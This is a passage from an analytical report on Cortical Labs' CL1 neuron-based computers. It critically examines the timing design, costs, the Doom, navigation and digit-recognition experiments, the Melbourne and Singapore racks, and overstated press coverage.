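Users control a CL1 with programs written in Python. Python is convenient, but its timing is imprecise because the computer may pause a program to do something else. Hogan and colleagues put the delay in systems that rely on Python alone at more than 60 milliseconds, and the delay varies from one response to the next. Engineers can avoid it by programming the electronics directly, but that is slow, specialized work.

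The CL1 divides the job of stimulating the neurons among three parts. The Python program specifies which electrodes should deliver which pulses. A driver, software inside the Linux operating system, passes the request to the electronics, where a field-programmable gate array (FPGA) produces the pulses on its own clock. An FPGA is a chip whose circuits engineers can reconfigure after manufacture.

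A program might ask for 20 pulses at 40 per second on electrodes 20, 42, 51 and 60. Each pulse sends two microamperes for 200 microseconds in one direction and then the other. Issuing the command can take as little as 3 microseconds, and if the electrodes are free, the first pulse starts 80 to 120 microseconds later. The electronics need at least 80 microseconds to prepare and accept new requests only every 40 microseconds, which would explain the range. Even at 120 microseconds, the CL1 is 500 times faster than a system with a delay of 60 milliseconds.

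That delay would rule out some experiments. For their 2001 training rule, Shahaf and Marom looked for a response within 50 milliseconds of a pulse, so a system that needed 60 would have missed the whole window. The Pong rig was already much faster, with a delay of 5 milliseconds according to the Romanian technology site itmania.ro. Speed has mattered less in the tasks CL1 cultures have done so far. In the navigation study, each move took seconds, so a few extra milliseconds would hardly have mattered.

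Consistent timing matters in almost any experiment, because differences of milliseconds between spikes can change synapses. If the software's delays varied by that much, researchers could mistake a timing fault for a change in the neurons.

The electronics place pulses on a grid of 20-microsecond steps, so they have to round most pulse rates. At 150 pulses a second, the gap between pulses should be 6,666.7 microseconds. The nearest multiple of 20 is 6,660, which gives 150.15 pulses a second, an error of 0.1%. The rounding is never off by more than half a step, or 10 microseconds, and the shortest gap that the system allows is 5,000 microseconds, at 200 pulses a second. The largest possible error is therefore

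10 / 5,000 = 0.2%

The program runs in a closed loop, reading the latest spikes and deciding what to do next up to 25,000 times a second. At that maximum rate, each round lasts 40 microseconds, of which the user's code can take about 33. If the code takes too long, the system stops with an error, because an experiment that fell behind unnoticed would produce misleading data. For a planned interruption, such as a message to another computer, a programmer can let the loop skip ahead to the present if it is no more than about five seconds behind.

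### What the software guarantees

Hogan and colleagues describe the software in terms of the behavior users can rely on. Commands to the same electrode run in a fixed order and never start earlier than requested. After a synchronization command, all the chosen electrodes start their next pulses together. The system accepts or rejects a group of commands as a whole, so a full queue never causes a culture to receive only part of a planned pattern.

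The contract doesn't cover the neurons, whose responses can differ between units and from day to day. Zhou and colleagues therefore ran each combination of settings on several units at once and combined the scores. To work out which settings mattered most, they used only combinations with results from at least four units. This is reasonable in research but would be expensive in a computing service, where a customer might need four machines to get one dependable answer.

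Programmers can test their code without neurons. Cortical Labs' documentation describes a simulator that runs on ordinary computers and accepts the same commands as a CL1. It generates random spikes or replays a recording, and its output doesn't respond to stimulation. Programmers can therefore use it to find errors in their code, but not to predict whether a culture will learn. Zhou and colleagues also used it to measure the score an agent would get from random spikes alone.

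A CL1 can save the raw voltage at every electrode 25,000 times a second, along with the spikes, the pulses and the state of the game. Kagan and colleagues report up to 6 terabytes of data per rack per day, which is up to 200 gigabytes per unit in a rack of 30, the size the company planned at launch. A culture may make only a few thousand decisions in a day, but researchers need this much data to check whether a supposed spike was really a trace of the stimulation.

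### Price and what a buyer must supply

At the CL1's launch, New Atlas gave an expected price of around $35,000, compared with about $85,000 for similar equipment. National Geographic's *Scientists want to build 'living' computers* later reported sales at $35,000 each. According to Live in the Future's *Biocomputing neurons for sale*, a rack of 30 costs $20,000 per unit, or $600,000 in total. Twenty units would cost $700,000 at the single-unit price, but the Singapore partners could have paid a quite different amount.

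Live in the Future also gives a price of $300 a week for renting one unit over the internet. At that rate, $35,000 pays for about 117 weeks, or more than two years. Renting a unit for six months, the longest a culture is supposed to last, would cost $7,800. FinalSpark charges $1,000 a month for access to a cluster of organoids, according to National Geographic.

A CL1 buyer has to pay for more than the unit itself. ChannelLife describes the units as made to order for advanced laboratories that can cultivate cells. A buyer following Zhou and colleagues' protocol would need stem cells or frozen neurons, coated chips, an incubator, liquid nitrogen, a regular supply of nutrient fluid and people trained to handle them. According to Cortical Labs' launch statement, quoted by New Atlas, buyers may also need approval from health agencies or bioethics committees, depending on the country and the use.

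Renting a CL1 avoids most of this. The Dresden group, from a department of communication networks, used one in Melbourne through the Cortical Cloud. Customers write code in a web browser and send it to the units, while Cortical Labs staff monitor the neurons. Because the program can run on the CL1 itself, a slow internet connection doesn't have to affect the timing of the pulses.

The cells need people to look after them wherever the CL1s are installed. Kagan and colleagues write that either a dedicated company or a partner laboratory can provide this care for remote users. An ordinary data center has neither the equipment nor the staff to grow neurons, so it can host CL1s only if a cell culture laboratory is close enough to supply new cultures and maintain existing ones.

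## What CL1 cultures did in the tests of 2026

### Doom and the software around it

Outside programmers can rent CL1s, so Cortical Labs no longer has to write every experiment itself. In February 2026 it released a video of about 200,000 human neurons playing the 1993 shooting game Doom. Sean Cole, an independent researcher, did much of the work. Scientific American's *Human neurons on a chip learned to play Doom* traces the project to a hackathon that the company organized with Stanford University. According to Popular Science's *Computer run on human brain cells learned to play ‘Doom’*, Cole took about a week to work out how to turn the game into stimulation for the neurons.

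The neurons played Doom badly. In the demonstration video, Alon Loeffler of Cortical Labs acknowledges that they play "a lot like a beginner" and die often in the game (Buntz, 2026, *The neurons playing Doom are actually testing a theory of intelligence*). The demonstration consists of a video and published code, not a controlled experiment with scores from repeated sessions.

At the resolution Cole chose, a Doom screen has 76,800 pixels. A CL1 has 59 electrodes for stimulation, so software has to decide what the neurons receive. Cole, in *doom-neuron*, the notes to the code, describes an encoder that is itself an artificial neural network. It takes in a reduced version of the picture and the distances to the walls in 12 directions, then chooses the electrodes and the rate, strength and number of pulses. The CL1 delivers the pulses and counts the spikes. A decoder then gives each possible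 move a score:

score = w₁n₁ + w₂n₂ + w₃n₃ + …

Here n₁, n₂ and so on are the spike counts on the different channels, and the w's are weights the software learns. A higher score makes a move more likely.

In the Pong experiment, the encoder and decoder stayed fixed during play. In Cole's system, both learn using PPO, one of the algorithms that Khajehnejad and colleagues had tested against the Pong cultures. Such a program would normally calculate how a small change in the encoder affects the final move, but nobody can do that calculation through living tissue. Instead, the encoder tries different stimulation patterns and becomes more likely to repeat those that led to higher rewards. The culture also receives feedback pulses, so the encoder, decoder and neurons could all be learning at once.

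Cole warns in his notes that a more complex, optional decoder "tends to start becoming a policy head", meaning it starts determining the moves itself. For the video, he used the simple formula above, partly to prevent this. His main evidence that the neurons matter comes from ablation, which means removing part of a system to find out what depends on it. When he replaced the culture's spikes with random ones or with zeros, the system learned nothing.

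With zeros, this result follows from the formula, because if every n is 0, every score is 0 whatever the weights are, and the decoder can't prefer any move. Random spikes contain no information about the game, so the decoder could learn at most a fixed preference for certain moves. The test therefore shows that the system needs spikes that depend on the stimulation, but a culture could supply those without learning. If pulses on certain electrodes always produced spikes in the same place, the encoder could learn to stimulate those electrodes whenever a left turn would help. The neurons would then only relay signals from the encoder to the decoder, and the test would still give the same result.

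Freezing the software is a better test. Cole writes that rewards still improved after he froze the encoder, which would be evidence that the neurons contributed. But he gives no figures and doesn't mention freezing the decoder, whose weights can change by default. Scientific American reports that the hybrid system did better than the algorithm alone, but it gives no scores either, and what the comparison shows depends on what the algorithm received in place of the spikes.

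A trade journalist, Buntz (2026), then ran the code without any neurons. *We ran the Doom neuron experiment 601 times in the cloud* describes 451 runs on a graphics chip and 150 on a laptop. Each of the 451 runs was a single game, with about ten games for each of 15 random starting points in each of three modes. Buntz counted any game that scored above −600 as a breakthrough, on a scale where −1,000 was the worst possible result.

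| Signal to the decoder | Games above −600 | Best game |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 27% | −100 |
| Random | 7% | −330 |
| Zero | 8% | −380 |

The agent never killed an enemy in any mode. Buntz concludes that the decoder is not sufficient by itself, and notes that only a test with live cells could show whether neurons learn. The results also weaken Cole's argument from ablation, because an intact signal did better than random and silent ones on a computer with no living cells. The same pattern on a CL1 would therefore not be evidence that a culture had learned.

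### A search through 1,296 settings

In the navigation study of May 2026, the encoder and decoder stayed fixed during each run, which removes the main difficulty with Doom. As the worked example of the odor-following agent showed, the software delivers the same pulses to every encoding electrode and reads the move from three other regions. Zhou and colleagues used 26 cultures and about 4,000 hours of interaction to find out which kinds of stimulation worked. They varied six settings:

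| Setting | Values tried | Values in the final 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest pulse rate, per second | 2, 3, 4, 5 | 4 |
| Highest pulse rate, per second | 40, 60, 80, 100 | 40, 60, 80 |
| Current, in microamperes | 1, 2, 2.5 | 2.5 |
| Pulse width, in microseconds | 40, 80, 160 | 40, 80 |
| Ticks per second | 1, 2, 4 | 1, 2 |
| Ticks per move | 2, 4, 8 | 4 |

A tick is the unit of time in which the software delivers stimulation. Four ticks at two per second, for instance, give two seconds of stimulation for each move. The number of combinations is

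4 × 4 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 1,296

The first stage tested these combinations on 16 cultures in episodes of 30 moves. An agent gained 2 points for reaching the food and lost 0.2 for hitting a wall. After any other move, its score changed with the strength of the odor. The maximum pulse rate mattered most, and moderate values of 40 to 60 pulses a second appeared to work best in the analysis.

The researchers took 64 combinations into the second stage, which used ten new cultures and the improved electrode layout. They ran each combination four times, for a total of 256 trials. In each trial, five cultures played one episode of 150 moves. The other five played five episodes of 30 moves, with two minutes of rest between episodes.

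Twelve combinations gave consistently better results than the controls. They are exactly the 12 possible with the values in the last column of the table. This is mildly reassuring, because if the results were due to chance, the 12 would more likely have been scattered across the search space.

### The comparison with a DQN

The cultures' best scores were 1.18 times those of a deep Q-network in the single long episode and 1.25 times in the five short ones. They were also 3.6 and 5.6 times the scores the software got by replaying recordings of spontaneous neural activity.

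Zhou and colleagues tried about 9,500 configurations of the DQN and tuned it for the same small number of moves that the cultures had. When they allowed it up to 1,000 episodes, it leveled off at about 0.75 of the maximum score. Every DQN configuration needed at least four times as many episodes to match what the cultures achieved after five, and the researchers note that the cultures hadn't leveled off.

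The result concerns the amount of experience rather than the time taken. Four times five episodes is 20 episodes, or 600 moves, which a laptop can simulate in well under a minute. A culture needs 15 to 30 minutes, plus rests, for its 150 moves.

Even as a statement about experience, the claim depends on which algorithm the cultures are compared with. The researchers' DQN learned from each move only once, to match the cultures. A standard DQN stores its experiences and learns from them repeatedly, which is one of the main ways it gets by with less data. The task is also so small, with three sensor readings and three moves, that a learner could use a table of nine numbers, one for the value of each move after each reading. In 150 moves, it would average about 17 tries for each number.

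Zhou and colleagues rejected such methods because they were "insufficient for capturing the complex learning dynamics" of biological and artificial networks. That is a reason to prefer a DQN for comparing two kinds of network, but not for showing that neurons need less experience than software, because a reader would then want to know how the best simple program performed.

The comparison also uses only the top results from each side, with the same percentage taken from both. This favors whichever learner varies more, and living cultures vary a lot. An average over all runs with the 12 chosen settings would have been more informative.

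### Did the best runs show learning?

The most direct evidence for learning is a measure that Zhou and colleagues call agreement, the share of moves that matched the sensor reading, such as a left turn when the odor was strongest to the left. Choosing at random among the three moves gives 0.33. For the cultures that played five short episodes, agreement developed as follows:

| Group | Ep. 1 | Ep. 2 | Ep. 3 | Ep. 4 | Ep. 5 |
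|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% | 0.39 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Top 10% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Bottom 10% | 0.28 | 0.26 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Bottom 1% | 0.21 | 0.19 | 0.20 | 0.18 | 0.16 |
| No cells | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| Shuffled decoder | 0.32 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.32 | 0.29 |

The rise from 0.39 to 0.53 is the study's most striking result, but it comes from very few runs. With 256 trials on five cultures, there were at most 1,280 runs, and 1% of that is about 13. The researchers don't give the count, but their unrounded fractions fit 392 moves per episode, which would be 14 runs with 28 scored moves each. If so, the average run went from 11 matching moves out of 28 to about 15. Agreement was no higher in the fourth episode than in the first, so the whole gain came in the last episode.

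The researchers also selected these runs for their scores, and selection can shape a learning curve even without any learning. If each episode's result is independent luck, picking the runs with the highest totals lifts all five episodes equally and produces a flat line above chance. If the ranking used only the final episode, the line would stay at chance and jump at the end. Zhou and colleagues define performance as the total score, but they don't state how they ranked the runs for this analysis.

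Now suppose that the cultures drift, as living tissue does, in ways that have nothing to do with the task. Runs that start out alike move apart over time. The highest scorers will be those that happened to drift in a useful direction, so their curve rises, while the curve of the lowest scorers falls. The table shows both. For a simple random drift with equal steps, choosing by total score would lift the five episodes above chance in the proportions

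5 : 9 : 12 : 14 : 15

This is a steady rise that flattens out. The line for the top 1% is nearly flat until a late jump, so simple drift doesn't explain it well. Either late learning or luck in the final episode would fit.

The larger groups allow a rough check, because drift alone should produce gains at the top and losses at the bottom of similar size. The top 10% gained 0.065 and the bottom 10% lost 0.040, leaving a small surplus that might be learning. The agreement tables have no row for all runs together, which would have been a better test than comparing extremes.

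Zhou and colleagues report a probability of 0.0005 that chance would produce the difference in slope between the top and bottom groups. They calculated it by shuffling the group labels 2,000 times, which can't give a value much lower than that. But this test requires labels that are independent of the outcome, and the researchers had assigned them by score.

### What the controls rule out

For the no-cell control, the team ran the game with matching settings on chips that held nutrient fluid but no neurons. Agreement stayed near 0.09, so the electronics can't solve the task by themselves. That is far below the 0.33 expected from random choice, probably because the empty chips favored one move. An agent that only moves forward, for example, soon ends up against a wall, where forward is never right.

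The level of 0.33 isn't a reliable baseline for a culture that favors some moves over others, either. The sensor gives the same reading for "right" and "behind", so an agent that always turned right would agree with it about half the time. Such an agent would never find food, so the top runs can't have been doing this. But agreement can still change because a culture has come to prefer a different move, even if its response to the odor stays the same. Comparing each run's agreement with the level expected from its own mix of moves and readings would remove this problem.

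In the shuffled-decoder control, the researchers took the recordings of the top runs and changed which region stood for which move. Three regions can be matched with three moves in six ways, and one of these was the true matching. Average agreement over the five false matchings fell from 0.32 to 0.29, and Zhou and colleagues conclude that performance depended on the correct layout.

The average adds no evidence of its own, however. Whichever region is busiest, exactly two of the six arrangements assign it to the correct move. The six agreement scores therefore always add up to 2, and the average of the five false ones must be

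(2 − true agreement) / 5

With a true agreement of 0.528, this gives 0.294, which is the published figure. The shuffled average would have fallen in the same way if the rise in the top runs had been due to chance alone.

One of the five arrangements swaps left and right but leaves forward in place. Agreement still rises under it, from 0.33 to 0.41, with about two-thirds of the original slope. Most of the improvement was therefore in moving forward at the right moment, as the researchers also say. The cultures got better at telling left from right too, but only in the last episode. Turns toward the odor outnumbered turns in the opposite direction by 6% of all moves in the first episode, 2 to 3% in the next three, and 12% in the fifth.

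The scoring rule may explain why. In the published formula, the strength of the odor depends only on the distance to the food. A turn doesn't change that distance, so even a correct turn apparently gets no reward, and the culture receives the same random pulses as after a mistake. It receives orderly pulses only after a forward move toward the food. A DQN can learn to make useful turns because it also estimates later rewards, but the culture's feedback includes no such estimate.

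Unlike the Pong experiment, the study had no control group of living cultures that received the same sensory pulses but no useful feedback. The results therefore can't show that feedback caused the change, because stimulation alone, or time, might also produce cultures that happen to improve.

### The researchers' answers

Zhou and colleagues anticipated some of these objections. They tried each combination of settings on several cultures and used the combined score, to avoid choosing settings that suited only one. In the second stage, they also tested the shortlist on new cultures of a different type. Most importantly, they applied the best settings to other cultures in other sessions and "found that learning was reproduced".

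That retest is the right way to address the selection problem, because a setting that did well by luck should fail on fresh tissue. It makes the result more credible, but the paper describes it in only a few sentences and doesn't give the number of cultures, their scores or the share that improved. Outsiders therefore can't judge how large or how common the effect is.

Zhou and colleagues also acknowledge that the effects of one trial may have carried over into the next, since cultures rested for only two minutes between trials, the same as between episodes. A culture that keeps what it has learned between episodes might be expected to keep it between trials too, yet even the best runs began not far above chance. Different stimulation settings in the next trial could explain this. The researchers avoid the word "memory" and leave the question to later work.

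### Telling a zero from a one

In July 2026, Schottlender and colleagues at Dresden reported using a single CL1 culture to help distinguish images of handwritten zeros and ones. Their best session reached 95.6%.

They first shrank each image from 28 by 28 pixels to 4 by 4 so that each pixel could have its own electrode. In the most successful method, a pixel's brightness set the spacing of the pulses in a short burst, from 20 to 120 milliseconds. The decoder, which they had trained beforehand, used the earliest spikes on the recording electrodes to choose a digit. A session covered 1,000 images and took about three hours.

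The culture received orderly pulses after a correct answer and five pulses per second for four seconds after a wrong one. The pulses after a wrong answer were slow but not obviously unpredictable.

| Encoding | What the decoder used | Sessions | Without feedback | With feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bursts | First spikes | 55 | 91.9% | 95.6% |
| Pulse rate | Spike counts | 3 | 85.9% | 62.1% |
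| Pulse rate | First spikes | 7 | 67.2% | 62.8% |
| Position in a cycle | Spike counts | 2 | 72.7% | 52.5% |
| Delay of the pulse | First spikes | 1 | 67.8% | 51.0% |

Each row gives the method's best session, not its average, and guessing would score 50%. Bursts were tested in 55 sessions and one other method in only one, so bursts had more chances to get a high score. This makes the table a poor basis for ranking the codes, including the rate code that Zhou and colleagues used. Schottlender and colleagues write that the number of sessions was unequal because access to cultures is limited, and that their results apply to only one culture.

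The trained decoder was already 91.9% accurate before the feedback began, so adaptation in the neurons can account for at most the last 3.7 percentage points. For the other four methods, accuracy fell once the feedback started. One likely reason is that the culture's responses changed while the decoder stayed frozen. The gain in the best burst session might be learning or drift that happened to raise accuracy.

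The natural comparison for a program without neurons is a linear classifier, which multiplies each of the 16 brightness values by a weight, adds up the results and checks whether the sum is above a threshold. Schottlender and colleagues don't report one. On the full-size images, such a classifier distinguishes zeros from ones with more than 99% accuracy. Shrinking the images removes detail but keeps the main difference. A one is a single stroke through the middle, while a zero has more ink and spreads it to both sides. A linear classifier would very probably still beat 95.6% on the 4-by-4 images, and it would take less than a second to train.

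If so, the culture made the task harder, because the stimulation contained enough information for a nearly perfect answer and some of it was lost in the tissue. The experiment is useful for comparing ways to communicate with neurons, which was its purpose, but it is not evidence that a CL1 is good at recognizing images.

With four different digits, accuracy with feedback dropped to 50.6%, compared with 25% for guessing. Schottlender and colleagues suggest that the culture may not represent enough distinct patterns with current stimulation and decoding methods.

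### Cultures with a built-in structure

Cortical Labs has tried to raise that limit by changing how the neurons connect. *Biological Reservoir Computing Using Modular Human iPSC-Derived Neuronal Networks*, a 2026 conference abstract by the company's Loeffler, Habibollahi and colleagues, compares ordinary flat cultures with cultures in silicone devices that divide the cells into small linked groups, or modules. The team used CL1s without giving the neurons feedback, and trained a simple program to classify the neurons' spikes.

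The modular cultures reached up to 88% on handwritten digits, but the medians for the more active ones were 69 to 75%. Ordinary flat cultures did poorly. Controls with the same firing rate stayed at chance, so the timing or location of the spikes must have carried information about the digit. This doesn't show that the digits were easier to recognize from the spikes than from the original pixels. The abstract omits how many different digits the cultures had to distinguish, so the 88% can't be compared with either of the Dresden figures.

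The modular cultures also did significantly better than organoids, which suggests that a three-dimensional clump of cells is not necessarily a better computer than a flat layer. This is relevant to Singapore because the university's announcement mentions organoids.

### A robot dog and Braille

In October 2026, two further results appeared in the news together, but only one came from Cortical Labs. The company had connected cultured neurons to a robot dog, and the neurons directed it toward a target on a simple map. Nield (2026), in *Scientists Have Built a Robot Dog Powered by Human Brain Cells*, gives no success rate, time or comparison with a conventional controller, and says the technology is not yet "particularly fast or efficient". Kagan called the dog "a simple demonstration".

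The robot dog almost certainly used a CL1, because *Lab-grown brains can now read Braille and guide robot dogs* (McRae, 2026) covers it alongside the company's CL1 navigation study. The two tasks are similar, but the navigation study used a simulated agent instead of a real robot. Kagan says robots already walk well, and he hopes neurons can improve how they decide where and when to act.

The Braille result was more than a year old and came from human brain organoids, not a CL1. In *Encoding Tactile Stimuli for Braille Recognition with Organoids*, Liu, Philamore and Ward-Cherrier (2025) used organoids they accessed over the internet through FinalSpark. A robot arm slid a touch sensor across 26 raised letters. Software divided the sensor's surface into eight areas, one for each electrode, and turned the strength and timing of contact into pulses.

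A conventional classifier then identified the letter from the number of spikes on each electrode. It was right 61% of the time with one organoid and 83% with three, compared with about 4% for guessing. The organoids received no feedback, so they could not learn the letters, and only the classifier was trained. Using three organoids also gave the classifier up to 24 spike counts instead of eight, which by itself can make letters easier to tell apart.

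## From the Melbourne site to the Singapore rack, March to August 2026

### Melbourne opens first

By August 2026, Cortical Labs was already running a larger group of CL1s in Melbourne. It had planned the site since the machine's launch, when Data Center Dynamics' *Australian startup Cortical Labs unveils world's first commercial biological computer* reported that the company wanted 120 units, in four stacks of 30, available over the internet by the end of 2025.

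The company began assembling racks that September, Chong told Information Age. In late 2025 it gave outside programmers early access to a smaller number of units, which led to the Doom project. On 10 March 2026, it launched the Melbourne site as a prototype "Bio Data Centre" and made it the basis of the Cortical Cloud. On 29 April, DataCentreNews UK's *Cortical Labs CL1 commercial milestone after AUD $245k grant* (2026) reported that the service was open to the public. The 120-unit figure comes from Cortical Labs itself, but it matches the earlier plan. If customers rented every unit at $300 a week, the site would bring in about $1.9 million a year. The company reports users from around the world but not how many.

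Much of the work in Melbourne is laboratory work. In *Staff at New Data Center Powered by Human Brain Cells*, Landymore relays Chong's interview with the technology site The Register. The neurons use up the oxygen and glucose in their fluid, so staff top these up daily. Staff also add nitrogen and carbon dioxide to the air around the cells to keep oxygen at 5%, about a quarter of the normal level. Preparing the machines for a job takes about a week because each customer needs particular cells in particular conditions.

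Chong told Information Age that the company replaces a CL1's tubing every five or six months and has kept cells alive for 500 days, nearly three times the six months it advertises. The advertised limit may therefore come from the tubing rather than the neurons.

### The agreement with DayOne

Cortical Labs announced its partnership with DayOne on the same day as the Melbourne launch. According to W.Media's *DayOne, Cortical Labs partner to build Singapore's first biological data center* (2026), the partners planned to start with a single rack of 20 units at the university. If that went well, they would move into one of DayOne's commercial buildings, where they might install up to 1,000 units.

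DayOne agreed to provide capital and "strategic input", and it also designed and supports the infrastructure around the rack. Cortical Labs supplies the CL1s and their software. The university is responsible for the cells, which are grown at the university's Life Sciences Institute by a group under Rickie Patani, a professor of neuroscience. The group knows how to make specific types of human neurons and glia, the brain's supporting cells, from stem cells. The machines therefore sit next to a cell culture laboratory, which DayOne could not have provided itself.

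On 11 March, NUS Medicine (2026) published a notice headlined "Biological Data Centre prototype established at NUS Medicine". The text below the headline shows that the rack was still a plan.

In August, NUS Medicine still wrote that the cells "will be cultured and grown" under Patani's supervision, so it is unclear whether the first neurons in the rack came from Singapore or Melbourne. The Singapore laboratory would have had enough time to grow them. On Zhou and colleagues' timetable, it would have started turning stem cells into neurons in late April or early May and put them onto their chips around 7 June for them to be ready on 6 August.

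### What the guests saw

The guests at the August showcase came from universities, technology companies and the data center industry. SynBioBeta's *DayOne Launches Singapore's First Biological Data Center Prototype* adds that public officials attended and that the guests toured the laboratory that supports the rack. They watched a demonstration of the CL1s, including the electrode arrays and the neurons' activity in real time.

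Such a demonstration can show that the cultures are alive and that the electronics can exchange signals with them, but not that they are doing useful computation, because an untrained culture also fires, both by itself and in response to pulses. NUS Medicine's account of the event mentions no scored task, customer's program or comparison with a conventional computer. Lower power use was the main argument for the project in the announcement of 17 August, but *A data centre rack running on living neurons is now operating* (Stan, 2026) points out that the announcement contained no energy figures.

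In March, DayOne said the partnership would focus first on benchmarking performance and efficiency. Cortical Labs also planned that month to compare the Melbourne units with conventional systems "over the coming months", according to Technology Decisions' *Cortical Labs launches biological data centre in Melbourne* (2026). In August, Entrepreneur Asia Pacific's *DayOne Moves Biological Computing From Lab to Server Rack in Singapore* noted that nobody had publicly shown a CL1 rack doing the same commercial AI work as a rack of graphics chips. As of 18 October, Nexithon Technologies' *The Biological Data Center* (2026) still found no published benchmark for the energy claim.

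### The rack since August

Nexithon Technologies describes the 20 units as "now processing data" but doesn't name a task. Tech Times UK's *Singapore Unveils 20-Unit Biological Computer Rack Using About 16 Million Neurons* (2026) reports that technicians supply gases and fresh nutrients every three days. This is less often than in Melbourne, and closer to the schedule Zhou and colleagues used for cultures still maturing. The Singapore cultures may not have been working hard yet, or the two laboratories may just have different routines.

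In October, Cortical Labs presented HIVE, a system of 15 linked CL1s. *Living computers forge a 'hive mind' and work together to outsmart AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports that the linked units divided tasks among themselves and did better on learning tests. *Makers of world's first biological computer combine 15 living computers* (Edwards, 2026) reports that early experiments suggest an advantage over conventional AI in certain tasks. If the gains hold up, they would matter for any rack, because all earlier published results came from cultures working separately. But HIVE is Cortical Labs' result, and we can't tell from the number of units where the experiment took place, since both sites have at least 15.

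As of early December 2026, the partners don't appear to have reported any experiment, customer or measurement from the Singapore rack. Four months is a short time to set up, run and publish an experiment with cultures that take three months to prepare, so the lack of reports is not evidence of failure. But it means all the evidence about what the rack can do comes from CL1s elsewhere.

### What the partners' terms can mean

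NUS Medicine calls the installation "the first independently operated biologically integrated server rack in the world". Cortical Labs runs the Melbourne racks itself, so the phrase probably means that this is the first rack run by someone other than the manufacturer. NUS Medicine doesn't name the operator.

It is also hard for anyone outside Cortical Labs to check whether the rack was the first. Slashdot's *World-First Biocomputing Platform Hits the Market* quotes a 2025 report in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that the first 115 CL1s would begin shipping that summer, at a lower price for buyers of a 30-unit rack. If one of those buyers had a full rack running before August 2026, the Singapore rack was not the first.

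The March agreement gave the benchmarking to DayOne, which is paying for the project, and Cortical Labs, which sells the machines, so the test would not be independent even with an independent operator. A good result would be more convincing if the university, or a laboratory outside the partnership, designed the test and published the data.

The term "data center" overstates the size of one rack in a research institute. DayOne's first conventional data center in Singapore, which the company expects to open in early 2027, is a 20-megawatt facility with about 40,000 square meters of floor space. The biological one has 20 machines, ten fewer than Cortical Labs' standard rack can hold. The partners call it a prototype, which can be small but should still test what makes a data center useful, such as serving remote customers reliably and replacing failed machines without interrupting their work.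 The Melbourne site, which has paying users and six times as many units, is closer to doing this, though it is also tiny beside commercial sites with tens of thousands of servers.

The partners use the word "organoids" when describing biological data centers in general, not when listing what the Singapore rack contains. In its March statement, as Technology Decisions reports it, Cortical Labs puts the word in brackets after "brain-like biological networks", as if flat cultures counted as organoids too. Schottlender and colleagues describe the electrodes in the Melbourne CL1s as a two-dimensional array, and the Singapore rack also uses CL1s.

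The difference between flat cultures and organoids affects what to expect from the rack. In *Can brain cells run computers?* (Min, 2026), Alysson Muotri, a stem cell researcher at the University of California, San Diego, doubts that a flat network of neurons would have "any major advantages" over silicon. Muotri thinks organoids could have more potential but notes that they are still experimental. Calling flat cultures organoids therefore suggests a potential that Muotri sees only in the more complex tissue. Loeffler and colleagues' modular cultures, however, classified digits better than organoids did, which is another reason not to treat the two as interchangeable.

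The most ambitious claim, from NUS Medicine, is that the rack demonstrates a way "to scale AI capacity with significantly lower power intensity". To most readers, AI capacity means the ability to train and run models such as chatbots, which a CL1 cannot do. The neurons could be a small part of a larger AI system, as in the Doom project, but conventional software might account for most of that system's performance. The neurons could also help scientists study how living networks learn, which might lead to better AI designs. DayOne lists "neuro-inspired AI research" among the planned uses. Such research is a realistic aim for 20 units in a research institute, but it does not increase the amount of AI that Singapore can run.

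The partners' other statements are more careful. Chong says that biological computing "supplements AI". W.Media's *DayOne, Cortical Labs, NUS Medicine launch Singapore's first Biological Data Center Prototype* (2026) reports that DayOne's press release describes biological computing as a possible complement to silicon infrastructure, suited to "certain computing tasks".

### Errors in the coverage

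Some of the press went further than the partners did. Tech Times UK called the rack a "biological supercomputer" and captioned its picture as the world's first supercomputer powered by human brain cells. A supercomputer calculates far faster than ordinary computers. At the pace of Zhou and colleagues' navigation task, 20 cultures working at the same time would make about three moves a second. Even Cortical Labs doesn't claim that the rack has a supercomputer's speed, and Kagan told Min that silicon computers remain far more effective at fast, precise calculation.

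IO+'s *World's first data center rack with living neurons unveiled* (2026) describes the rack as "capable of performing AI tasks energy-efficiently", but the August demonstration included no such task. Pereira (2026) leaves the word "prototype" out of the headline, *Singapore Just Built a Data Center With 16 Million Living Human Neurons*, and treats the number of neurons as a fact, though it is about four times the best-documented figure. Tech Times UK calls the 16 million an estimate.

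Other errors date from March. Tom's Hardware's *Human brain cells set to power two new data centers* lists DayOne as a partner in both the Melbourne and Singapore sites, as do TechSpot and Landymore. DayOne's announcement covers only Singapore and describes Melbourne as a site Cortical Labs had already launched. The mistake probably arose because the two announcements came out on the same day. Live Science wrote that Cortical Labs hadn't disclosed how many units it had in Melbourne and guessed that there were tens of them, but the company had said at the launch that there were 120.

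Data Center Dynamics had earlier reported, in error, that one CL1 uses 850 to 1,000 watts. IEEE Spectrum gave that figure for a rack of 30.

### The partners' case

The case for the project starts with Singapore's limits on data centers. The government allocates new capacity in rounds. The second, which opened in December 2025, offers at least 200 megawatts, enough for ten facilities like DayOne's first, to operators that meet higher standards for efficiency and green energy. DayOne cites a forecast that data centers in Southeast Asia could need 10.7 gigawatts by 2035, about four times as much as in 2025. A company that can't freely build more data centers has good reason to look for computers that do more with the same power, and it can risk a small investment in one that may not work. Jamie Khoo, DayOne's chief executive, describes the prototype as "a step toward demonstrating" that computing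 can grow while becoming less resource-intensive.

This argument depends on the CL1 taking over work that another computer would otherwise do, which the rack has yet to demonstrate. If the CL1 does new work instead, it adds to total electricity use, however little it consumes.

DayOne also had a commercial reason to seek attention. According to Entrepreneur Asia Pacific, Bloomberg reported on 11 August, between the showcase and the university's announcement, that the company had confidentially filed to sell shares in the United States and was considering raising about $5 billion. Being associated with a new kind of computing could help a conventional data center company stand out to investors. This is a reason to wait for measurements, though it doesn't make the research less sincere.

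Chong bases his case more on how neurons learn than on how much electricity they use. He argues that they need far less data than conventional AI and adapt as conditions change, which would be valuable where examples are scarce. Kagan gave Min the example of his own small daughter, who needs only a couple of pictures to learn what a dog is, while a machine learning program may need tens of thousands.

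The comparison is unfair to the program because a child who sees a first picture of a dog has a brain shaped by evolution and has already spent many months looking at the world. An AI model that has already trained on many images can also learn a new category from a few examples. The child is also a poor stand-in for a culture, which has no eyes, no such experience and no inborn wiring for recognizing animals. The navigation study, in which cultures did better than a DQN with the same small number of moves, is better evidence for Chong's argument, but that result has the weaknesses already described.

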